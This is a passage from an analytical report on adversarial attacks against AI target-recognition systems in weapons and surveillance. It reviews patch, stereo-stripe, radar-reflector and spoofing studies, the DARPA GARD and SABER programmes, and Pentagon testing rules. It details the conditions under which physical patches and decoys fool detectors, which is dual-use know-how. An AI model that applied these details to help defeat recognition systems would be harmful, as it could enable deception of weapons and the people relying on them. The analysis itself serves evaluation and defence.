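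A separate small YOLOv8 detector examines each source and gives every contact a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system then makes three checks:

1. Another source should also report the contact, if it is within range.
2. The positions should agree, after the software converts radar positions into camera coordinates.
3. The details should agree. A contact that AIS describes as an oil tanker should not have the radar echo of a buoy.

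Each check adds a fixed amount to the confidence score if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails:

final score = C + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, limited to the range 0 to 1

C is the original score, each δ is the size of an adjustment, and each s is +1 for a pass or −1 for a failure. Suppose every adjustment is 0.3. If a false vessel in the camera image has a score of 0.5, its score drops to 0.2 after one failed check and to 0 after two. A real vessel's score rises from 0.5 to 1 if it passes two checks.

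The table gives the average error in confidence, which is how far the confidence was from 1 for a real contact or from 0 for a false one. All the attacks were meant to create false contacts.

| Test | Single-source detectors | With a conventional defence | DFCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.38 | | 0.25 |
| Altered pixels in the radar and AIS displays | 0.69 | 0.33 (JPEG compression) | 0.54 |
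| Patch in the camera image | 0.50 | 0.43 (adversarial training) | 0.00 |
| 1 false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | | 0.00 |
| 3 false contacts | 0.80 | | 0.69 |
| 5 false contacts | 0.78 | | 0.64 |

DFCR rejected every camera patch, while adversarial training barely reduced the detector's confidence in them. The patches created false vessels that neither the radar nor AIS could confirm, so this is the case in which an attack does leave the other sensors intact. Unlike most of the research, the test also concerns false positives.

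The results were weaker when the attack reached more than one source. JPEG compression did better than DFCR against altered pixels, although Walter and colleagues note that it can also erase small, distant vessels. The perfect result against false AIS or radar signals was for a single false contact, and with three the average error fell only from 0.80 to 0.69. More may have got through because false contacts sometimes lie close enough together to confirm one another.

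The researchers designed the attacks to fool the single-source detectors, not the checks. An adaptive attacker would try to create a false contact that passes the checks, for instance by pairing a false AIS message with a real object of about the right size. Walter and colleagues added the third check because they found in preliminary tests that a false AIS message and a well-placed buoy could fool a basic fusion system. They argue that building a decoy as large as a tanker would rarely be worth the effort. Decoys of land targets such as tanks cost less because they are much smaller.

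The checks can also lower the scores of real vessels. In the test without an attack, confidence improved on average but varied more. The reported spread of errors means that at least one real contact ended with a score of 0.23 or less, below the default detection threshold of 0.3. A wooden boat without AIS that returns a weak radar echo might also fall below the threshold. Walter and colleagues did not test attacks that hide a vessel. An enemy who made one source miss a target would lower the system's confidence in the other sources' detections.

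A weapon could not use the system unchanged, because most military vehicles do not broadcast their identity, and an enemy ship can switch its transmitter off or send a false identity. With only the camera and the radar left, the system could not tell which was wrong when they disagreed. The attacks in the measured tests changed screenshots of the vessel's displays, not the radio signals or the scene at sea. DFCR passes its scores to a remote operator and does not block a contact by itself. It took 0.28 seconds per scene on a laptop-class computer, against 0.10 for the ordinary detectors, although the researchers had not optimised the program.

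The idea of checking physical facts does carry over. A radar can measure whether a supposed tank has the size and speed of a tank, and this check does not require another neural network that an attacker could fool with a pattern. The safest use of such checks in a weapon is probably to veto a strike.

### Two cameras with the same weakness

Adding another sensor of the same kind does not provide this sort of check. Many robots and drones judge distance with a stereo pair, two cameras a short distance apart. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

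distance = f · b / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, b is the spacing between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart, a shift of 20 pixels means a distance of 10 metres.

Stripes make the shift ambiguous, because each stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as a matching cost C, which is low where the two images agree:

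C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns), for any whole number n

where x is a point in the left image and s is the width of one repetition. If the stripes in the example repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15, 20 and 25 pixels fit equally well. The software could then place the object at 13.3, 10 or 8 metres. Both cameras work perfectly and their images agree, but the agreement is about the wrong stripe.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's software judged part of it to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Fences and other regular structures can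 cause the same error without an attacker.

*DepthVanish* reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to distort a distance estimate, but not every repeating pattern works. In one test, a small patch with simple repetition had almost no effect, leaving the estimate at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. The paper therefore looks for more structured patterns. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an object's whole surface with a texture that makes the object's estimated depth blend into the background. The texture worked across different viewpoints, lighting and weather, both in simulation and with real stereo cameras. In a complete driving system, it led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

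An error in distance could make a weapon's estimate of size wrong too, so a harmless object might pass a check on its dimensions. An object 2 metres wide at 8 metres appears as wide in the image as one 3.3 metres wide at 13.3 metres, and these are roughly the widths of a car and a tank. Most weapons choose targets at much longer distances, but the ambiguity depends on the matching method, not on the range.

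The University of Florida team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns. Rampazzi prefers these changes to training on more examples of troublesome patterns because they address the cause of the error. Another remedy is to add a lidar, which measures distance without matching two images, so stripes should not cause the same error.

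## Outdoor trials and simulated operations

To affect a weapon, an attack designed on a computer must still work when it is printed and viewed in sunlight, through dust and from a distance. A few research teams have tested this by putting patterns on real cars and people and filming them from the air. One of these trials was part of a wider study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

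The team imagines the American military searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, SAR and receivers that intercept communications. AI analyses each feed, fusion software combines the detections, and people review the results. The enemy cannot get into the system, so it has to change the asset or the signals that the sensors record. The team studied only hiding, not decoys or other false targets, because time and resources were limited and its sponsor preferred that focus. Since the scenario involves surveillance with human review, its results cannot show how often an autonomous weapon would strike the wrong vehicle.

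### A Jeep in the desert

The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in California, among cabins, trees and open desert, while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main patches were squares of matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of what is evidently the same trial.

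The attacks targeted three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, each trained on a different kind of overhead image. The attackers had full knowledge of all three. The table gives results for patches inserted digitally into test images. The first figure in each cell is mean average precision, and the second is mean average recall, which measures how many of the real objects the detector finds.

| Training images | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
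|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5% / 12% | 3% / 7% | 2% / 3% |
| Cars seen from aircraft | 45% / 62% | 27% / 38% | 0% / 1% |
| A Humvee seen from a drone | 71% / 77% | 71% / 76% | 2% / 73% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero. For the Humvee model, only precision fell that far. The model still found the Humvee nearly as often as before, but it also reported many objects that did not exist. An analyst might lose the real vehicle among these false detections, and an autonomous weapon might strike at one of them.

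The printed patches had much less effect. With the drone at about 100 feet (30 metres), the detectors sometimes reported the Jeep as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues, however, report that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The patches were meant to attract false detections and suppress the detection of nearby objects, so the two accounts are consistent if splitting the Jeep in two does not count as success.

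This also makes the trial a weak test of hiding a vehicle. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that it makes no practical sense to put a patch that attracts detections on the vehicle one wants to hide. They put it there because that was a convenient way to film the patch against many backgrounds.

### Why the printed patches failed

Hartnett and colleagues checked their procedure for mistakes. The patches produced false detections when the researchers photographed them close up with a phone and when they inserted them digitally into the desert footage. The team mainly suspects that the problem was size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect.

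Each pixel of the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres wide, but the team printed it about forty times smaller. Flying a drone low makes up for some of this difference, but the patch appears at the right size only from one height. The researchers prepared just one of their patches for changes of scale, and only for sizes between half and twice the original.

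A limit of 100 feet therefore does not apply to other cameras. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view. From 30 metres, a patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 68 pixels, but from 500 metres it covers only about 4. If a lens narrows the field of view to 6°, the patch covers about 45 pixels from 500 metres. A weapon needs enough detail to recognise its target, and a lens that provides this detail also makes the patch clearer.

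Zhang and colleagues estimate that an enemy would need patches at least as large as football fields, which would be too big for mobile vehicles. But they are considering distant surveillance, and compare their trial with a sensor 250 kilometres away, whereas a munition comes much closer. Even so, a patch that worked only within 30 metres would probably take effect too late, because a munition flying at 50 metres per second would hit the vehicle 0.6 seconds after coming into range.

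### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a patch would fail on video even if it worked 99% of the time. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle in one frame out of every hundred:

100 frames ÷ 30 frames per second ≈ 3.3 seconds between detections

They consider this enough for a clever program to track the vehicle accurately. They add in a note that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, so that each frame gives the detector an independent chance.

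Neighbouring video frames show the vehicle from almost the same angle, in the same light and at the same distance, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If the patch fails in one per cent of an hour's frames, and only from one direction, the drone might detect the vehicle for 36 seconds in a row and miss it for the rest of the hour.

Independent errors would not guarantee a track either. If the software requires detections in three successive frames, it would wait about a million frames on average, or more than nine hours. If it accepts any three detections within ten seconds, it would succeed in about 58% of ten-second periods, but it would also turn more false detections into tracks. The software would also have to work out which detections come from the same object, since a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second moves 50 metres in 3.3 seconds.

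The benefit of combining video frames, like that of combining models in an ensemble, depends on how independent the errors are. The 3.3-second figure is a best case for the defender. Still, an enemy has to fool the weapon continuously, which is harder than fooling it in a single photograph.

### Stolen models and reserve models

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a single gradient step. The network's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker had the model itself. It fell to 10% when the attacker had only the training data and the network's design, and to 18%, still too low to be useful, when the attacker had neither.

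They then tested a defence they call shelved models. The owner divides the training data into several parts, trains one model on each, installs one of the models and keeps the others in reserve. If the enemy steals the installed model, the owner replaces it with one from the reserve, so the enemy has to attack a model it has not seen.

The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each on a third of the data, and their accuracy under the black-box attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. The full model's accuracy after a theft was 8%. Using the reserve models would therefore raise accuracy by two to four percentage points if the enemy had stolen the installed model, and lower it by six to eight if it had not. They advise using the reserves only when theft is likely.

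These figures are a poor basis for rejecting reserve models altogether. Under attack, all the models scored close to 10%, the score expected from random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes, and none had adversarial training. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, secrecy protected adversarially trained models much better than ordinary ones, so reserve models might be more useful with such training.

The team also tried shuffling the pixels of each image in a secret order before classifying it. Shuffling made the attacks much less effective, but it lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 20% because it destroys the local shapes that such networks rely on. An enemy who captured a munition could recover the secret order along with the model.

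### Radar reflectors and retraining

For radar, Zhang and colleagues used a version of MSTAR with the vehicle images pasted into larger scenes, so a detector had to find the vehicles before identifying them. They simulated the echo of a corner reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide and added it to the images.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
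| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining on such images | 56% |

Retraining, a simple form of adversarial training, here recovered almost all the performance lost to the reflectors. But the reflectors were at the centre of the vehicles in both training and testing, and an enemy could put them somewhere else. The team also searched for the most damaging positions for three reflectors and found that they did the most damage close to a single vehicle, but did not report retraining against that arrangement. In the SMGAA tests, a network trained on computed scatterers still misclassified more than half of the images containing three scatterers.

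Another reason Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a bad way to hide a vehicle is that reflectors show up as bright spots, which attract attention and might lead the other side to send a camera. But an enemy trying to make a weapon waste its shots would want that attention.

Retraining also requires someone to notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing the software takes hours, but they give no typical time for discovering the problem, because that depends on luck and on how often people check. Attacks that hide objects are especially hard to notice. An attack would be even harder to notice with a munition that destroys itself, since it may leave no record of its sensor data.

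The study's audio tests support its argument that an enemy will often prefer simpler methods to adversarial attacks. Speaker-identification software was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under an adversarial attack, 56% with added static and 32% at a reduced sampling rate. The comparison is biased towards the simple methods, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software. The team did not compare adversarial and simple methods on vehicles, for example a patch and a camouflage net.

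### Sensor fusion and the Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor, but they tested each sensor separately and never attacked a fused system. They argued that fooling all the sensors at once would be much harder. A printed patch, for instance, would not fool a radar. This is plausible, but they also stated that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor. In 2021, Tu and colleagues had already simulated a roof object that disturbed both a camera and a lidar, and patches against visible and infrared cameras followed in 2023. Zhang and colleagues also call ensembles a powerful countermeasure, citing Pang and colleagues' method, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced that method's accuracy under attack to 0% in 2020.

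Zhang and colleagues take their main evidence on how to combine sensors from an accident. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car equipped with a lidar, a radar and a camera killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Drawing on the official accident report, they write that the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. It also assumed that anything in the class "other" was standing still.

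At an ordinary walking pace, a person covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. The software could have used a record of her positions to predict that she was about to cross the car's path, whether it classified her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

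Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple majority vote may not be enough, because an unusual object can confuse several sensors at once. They believe that two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly before the crash. But they also infer that the car relied on each sensor's detections as they came in instead of fusing the data. The crash is therefore clearer evidence of the danger of losing earlier detections than of the weakness of voting.

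They recommend that the software keep a running list of objects. It should match each new detection to an object on the list, whatever class the sensor reports, and use the object's history when classifying it. Tracking makes hiding harder, because a vehicle has to fool the sensors the whole time they observe it. False targets need more care, because a weapon's decision depends on the object's class, whereas a car can brake for any obstacle without identifying it. If the software gave too much weight to old classifications, it could keep treating a bus as a tank after the sensors had started to report it correctly. A weapon could instead treat frequent changes of class as a reason not to strike.

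### Patches on real cars

A trial in Adelaide, Australia, gave less reassuring results than the Jeep trial. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed patches to lower a detector's objectness score. They printed a patch about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for a car's roof, and strips 3.2 metres long to lay on the ground around it. They filmed three cars, on a side street from the tenth floor of a building and in a car park from a drone.

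The table gives the average score with a patch as a percentage of the score without one. All these cars were stationary.

| Car and patch | Side street, from 40 metres up | Car park, from 60 metres up |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, roof patch, in sun | 25% | 51% |
| White, roof patch, in sun | 29% | 75% |
| Grey, roof patch, in shade | 26% | |
| White, roof patch, in shade | 20% | |
| Blue, roof patch, in shade | | 21% |
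| Grey, ground strips, in sun | 43% | |
| White, ground strips, in sun | 75% | |

The roof patches also worked on moving cars, whose scores fell to 29% and 34%. The patches had these effects from well above the 100 feet at which RAND's patches stopped working, which shows that a better design can still work after printing and at some distance.

A lower score does not always hide the car. If a car normally scores 0.9, a fall to 25% of that leaves 0.23, well below the detection threshold of 0.5 the researchers used elsewhere in the study. A fall to 75% leaves 0.68, so the detector still reports the car. The two cars that the team filmed in sunlight at both sites were also easier to detect from 60 metres than from 40. This fits RAND's finding that the effect fades with height, although the patches and scenes also differed.

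The trial also lacked a comparison with ordinary printed patterns. In the digital tests, random roof patterns lowered the score by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park because they covered part of the car. The printed patches lowered the scores of the two sunlit cars in the car park by 49% and 25%. Only the 79% fall in the blue car's score is clear evidence that the patch's design mattered from 60 metres.

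Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reprint the Adelaide outdoor figures and add new digital tests. In the digital tests, a designed roof patch lowered mean average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%, and a random one to 20.0%. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the designed patterns, but the random patch caused a drop 72% as large.

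They also compared the two kinds of patch. The ground strips lowered objectness more in digital tests, but the roof patch worked better outdoors. They suggest that the strips' pattern depends on the car's surroundings, so small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disrupt it. A developer who chose attacks for adversarial training by their digital results might therefore prepare the recogniser for the attack that works less well outdoors.

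Both Adelaide patches also had unusually favourable conditions, because the attackers had full knowledge of the detector and designed each patch with hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it. An army can collect such photographs for a depot or an airfield, but hardly for a vehicle that moves through unfamiliar country.

### Viewing angle

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory studied what limits the effectiveness of an adversarial patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) identifies the patch's size as a driving factor in its success. For *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021), Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina studied the effect of viewing angle. They inserted patches into photographs, rotated them by computer and tested them on an ordinary image classifier, without filming anything outdoors.

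Attack success fell steeply when the camera was about 60° to one side of the patch and reached zero by about 70° in almost every case, even with patches designed for angles up to 60°. A flat patch appears half as wide from 60° as from straight ahead, and about a third as wide from 70°.

This would matter a great deal for a patch on a vehicle's roof. Suppose a munition approaches at a height of 100 metres. At a ground distance of 300 metres, it sees the roof from 72° off the perpendicular, and the patch should have no effect. The angle falls to 60° at 173 metres. If the munition then dives straight at the vehicle at 50 metres per second, the patch has about four seconds to work.

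Lennon and colleagues also provide some rare evidence on how often patches produce a specific wrong label, which an enemy would need to make a system mistake a bus for a tank. They designed patches to produce 15 different labels. Averaged over all the angles tested, the five easiest labels appeared 34–52% of the time, depending on the range of angles used in designing the patches, and the five hardest 6–9%. The labels were everyday objects such as a mailbox, so we can't infer from these figures where military vehicles would fall in this range.

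Later tests with printed patches found different limits. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), patches withstood rotations of up to 40° about two axes but lost their effect beyond 20° about the third. They also stopped working when the image was too bright for the camera to record the colours, as could happen in desert sun. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports erratic results across distances, but some patches kept an effect at extreme angles. *AngleRoCL* (2025) describes a way to design patches that work from more directions than an earlier type, which fooled a stop-sign detector only from the front. The 60° limit is therefore a reasonable guide for many flat patches but not a guarantee. It does not apply to a pattern covering a whole vehicle, because some part of the vehicle usually faces the camera.

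APRICOT, a public set of photographs of adversarial patches that Braunegg and colleagues published in 2020, lets developers test a recogniser or a defence without printing or filming anything. But the photographs are fixed, so they can't include patches designed to beat newer defences.

### Clothing against drones

*VFACamou*, the clothing design described earlier, is one of the more recent attacks tested with a drone. Its designers optimised the pattern on a rendered person in many poses, keeping the colours close to those of military camouflage. They then printed it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed someone wearing them outdoors.

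In digital tests, a clothing pattern designed against the detector Faster R-CNN hid the person from it 93.0% of the time, and from seven other detectors 40.3% to 95.6% of the time. A pattern designed against YOLOv8 worked only 13.6% of the time on YOLOv9. An enemy who guesses wrong about which detector a weapon uses could therefore lose most of the clothing's benefit.

The designers raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN from 59.0% to 93.0% by rendering the person at several sizes, a result that bears directly on RAND's findings. The sizes varied only by a factor of 1.5, far less than a weapon would encounter on its approach. Still, the gain suggests that sensitivity to size is partly a design fault that an attacker can correct.

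The drone test is harder to interpret. The designers report strong results on five detectors under changing poses, angles and distances, but do not state the distances. They also made the pattern only for cameras 2° to 18° above the horizontal. At a ground distance of 100 metres, a camera at 18° is about 32 metres up. The results may not hold for a munition that dives steeply.

Other recent tests took place at much shorter range. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), people wore patches 24 centimetres wide, which worked best when the camera was 1 to 1.5 metres away. Tests at this range are more relevant to door cameras than to drones.

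### What the newer attacks change, and which trials tested a defence

Newer attacks have made part of RAND's reassurance out of date. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that a printed patch will not hide a vehicle from a distant wide-angle camera. But their trial is weak evidence that physical attacks fail in general, because its patches were the wrong size and were not meant to hide the vehicle carrying them. The Adelaide trial shows that better patches can work from at least 40 metres up. Whole-vehicle patterns, tested on scale models, avoid some of the limits of a flat patch.

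There is little evidence either way at longer range. None of the trials that gave a distance filmed from higher than about 120 metres, while a weapon may have to choose its target from several times as far away. Like the laboratory tests, the trials used public detection models and civilian vehicles.

| Test | Setting | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep, Zhang and colleagues | Outdoors, up to about 120 metres | None |
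| Cars, Du and colleagues | Outdoors, 40 and 60 metres | None |
| Clothing, *VFACamou* | Outdoors, distance not stated | None |
| Rotated patches, Lennon and colleagues | Simulation | None |
| Radar reflectors, Zhang and colleagues | Simulation | Retraining |
| Small photographs, Zhang and colleagues | Digital | Reserve models, pixel shuffling |

The three outdoor trials all ran undefended detectors, so they give no evidence on whether adversarial training, an ensemble or a second sensor would have helped. RAND suggests running several models trained for different target sizes and combining their outputs. This would exploit a patch's sensitivity to size, but the team did not test it, and an attacker could design a pattern against all the models together. Woo and Lee propose looking for odd patterns on vehicles and checking whether detections stay consistent from frame to frame, but leave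 both to future work.

Zheng and colleagues' short-range experiment with printed patches, in which one defence removed people from the image by mistake, remains the closest thing to a physical test of camera defences. A drone trial could reveal similar faults in other defences, and the teams in California and Adelaide already had the footage to look for them. Running a defended detector on the same videos would take little work and would show whether it still finds the car. The videos couldn't be used to test the defence against an enemy who knows about it, because that enemy would print a different patch.

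## Weapons in service, official test programmes and wartime reports

Armed forces have the weapons, test ranges and full-sized military vehicles that academic researchers lack. They could test a defended recogniser against decoys and camouflage in the field, which the outdoor trials did not do. DARPA, one of the sponsors of the MSTAR radar images, has funded two relevant programmes, one on defences and one on attacks.

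### GARD and its tools

DARPA's *GARD* describes the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. The programme started from the view that most defences worked only against particular attacks, and that the usual tests relied on simple measures that might have little to do with security. It aimed to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defences against broad categories of attack, and test them in scenarios. A scenario might specify that the attacker can put a printed pattern on a parked lorry but cannot alter the image data.

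Researchers from Google, IBM, the University of Chicago and two defence contractors, MITRE and Two Six Technologies, produced four public resources:

| Resource | Use |
|---|---|
| Armory | Running the same tests on many defences |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Defending models and measuring how they stand up to attack |
| APRICOT | Testing detectors on photographs of printed patches |
| Self-study repository | Practising on sample defences, each built on a common idea |

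A weapon's developer could use Armory, which is public test software, to evaluate a secret model without showing the model to anyone. An enemy can download the same software to test its camouflage.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both digital noise and physical patterns. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for military use. The tools were therefore general-purpose software, and their transfer is not evidence that any weapon uses them. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

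Neither DARPA's description of GARD nor DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a summary by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, gives a figure for how well any defence worked. Calling a defence "state-of-the-art" only compares it with other defences. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, also from 2024, still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. The programme's budget papers describe earlier defences as brittle and attribute this to a focus on individual attacks and weak testing. Tramèr and colleagues reached much the same conclusion after breaking thirteen defences in 2020.

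### SABER's attacks on whole vehicles

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attacks. *SABER* states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risk to battlefield AI systems is therefore largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

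Nobody has shown whether the attacks succeed or fail in operations, so the lack of evidence should not reassure a weapon's owner. The Adelaide trial does not settle the question, because although it took place outdoors, it used a public detector and a carefully prepared scene. An army that had fooled an enemy's weapon in combat would also have good reason to keep it secret.

SABER is setting up a red team to play the enemy. Contractors develop the attacks, a government team carries them out, and "blue teams" supply the vehicles. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, marks eight points where an enemy could interfere with a system, including the scenes from which developers collect training data, the sensors, the stored data and the model itself. Adversarial patches appear at only one of these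 points. Interviewed for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that security work had concentrated too much on the model alone.

The same criticism applies to the three defences. Adversarial training and sensor fusion address altered inputs, not corrupted training data. If an enemy had corrupted the data, every member of an ensemble trained on them could have the same fault.

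SABER plans two exercises of nine months each, with four experiments in each exercise.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Sensors | Camera, thermal, lidar, radar, GPS, vegetation index | Camera, optional thermal |
| Blue team's measure | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |
| Directions from which an attack can reach it | Along predictable paths | Any direction |

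The ground vehicle comes from RACER, a programme for driverless off-road vehicles. DARPA reports that RACER has finished its final experiment at Fort Irwin in California. One prospective contractor said that the ground test vehicles carried colour cameras and lidar, while the aerial ones carried colour and thermal cameras. The contractor asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team "will need to consider effects on multiple sensors".

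SABER could therefore produce the first official evidence on whether fusion holds up in the field. The drone has the same pair of cameras that Wei and colleagues fooled with shaped patches from a few metres away. But measuring what the second sensor contributes would also require runs with one sensor switched off. The contractor asked about such runs, and DARPA did not mention them in its answer.

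The red team will also work with different amounts of information, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. Comparing the results would show how much less effective a weapon becomes after an enemy captures one. So far, researchers have measured this only in tests on small photographs.

### What SABER's score measures

Bastian's presentation combines the results of an experiment into one score for the red team:

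R = 1 / (a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to a common range. The weights a, b and c add to 1. A more damaging attack lowers P, which raises R.

Suppose a vehicle normally averages 10 metres per second and an attack slows it to 4, so P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5 and the three weights are equal, R is 2.14. If the team later prepares the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises by 56% to 3.33, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. SABER aims to increase R by 20% by the third experiment of each exercise, with a goal of 40% for the fourth. Assessing how vulnerable the vehicle is would require P on its own.

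The measures also provide little information about mistaken strikes, because a drone that overlooks a tank and one that hits a bus both count as mission failures. The ground vehicle doesn't look for targets, so slowing it down tests how it assesses terrain and obstacles. DARPA's answers also indicate that the assessment will include the decisions of a human supervisor, who may catch errors that an autonomous weapon would act on.

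SABER will not test defences systematically. DARPA says in its answers that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the blue teams. Kitware (2026), a software company with a $4 million contract, announced that it would develop techniques to protect against attacks, but the work it describes consists of physical attacks and evaluation tools. If a vehicle in the exercises has an adversarially trained recogniser, its results will be informative only if they can be compared with those of a version without adversarial training.

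The results may not be made public, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA has to approve every publication. In early 2025 DARPA expected the programme to start that November, which would have put the ground exercise between about March and November 2026. The contract dates suggest a delay. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware announced its two-year contract in May. Both announcements describe planned work and contain no findings.

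### Rules on testing against a deceiving enemy

American rules already require the kind of test that SABER is trying to develop. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, for which a person chooses the target. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If a weapon contains AI, its developers must design it to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".

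DOT&E evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards for testing in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. It also approves the operational test plans of major programmes. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons said testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected against adaptive adversaries. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls the newer phrase, "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. The Arms Control Association counts six uses of the phrase in the 2023 text and none in the original. The change is partly a matter of honesty, since no set of tests can ensure that a neural network will withstand every attack, but it leaves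 someone to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The wording on countermeasures is also new. The older directive's list of possible causes of failure, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), already included spoofing and decoys, but the 2023 wording requires tests to cover countermeasures. The phrase "realistic and practicable" is still open to interpretation. For example, a developer could leave out white-box attacks as unrealistic, even though an enemy may recover a munition with its software intact.

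The directive also affects how quickly an army can respond to new camouflage. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms or the expected countermeasures have changed beyond what the earlier approval covers. RAND's researchers estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. If retraining on the enemy's new pattern requires new approvals, they could take longer than the engineering. Otherwise, the army can update the recogniser quickly, but fewer people check whether the update has made it worse at something else, as scatterer training made recognition worse under PGD attacks.

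Semi-autonomous weapons, and weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, do not need these senior approvals, but the testing requirements still apply to them. Whether a weapon needs the approvals therefore depends on how officials classify it. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

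Two years after the directive took effect, Bastian said in his presentation that the Pentagon had no proving ground or adequate tools for AI red teams, and no proper guidelines for certifying them. He was making the case for his own programme, so he had reason to stress the gaps. Still, his statement came from inside the Pentagon, and it is a reason not to treat approval under the directive as proof that a recogniser withstands adaptive attacks.

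NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI are more general, calling for testing and assurance of a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. Britain and most other NATO members must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The article does not prescribe how to test them, so a state could carry out the review without testing the weapon against decoys.

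### Munitions that already combine sensors

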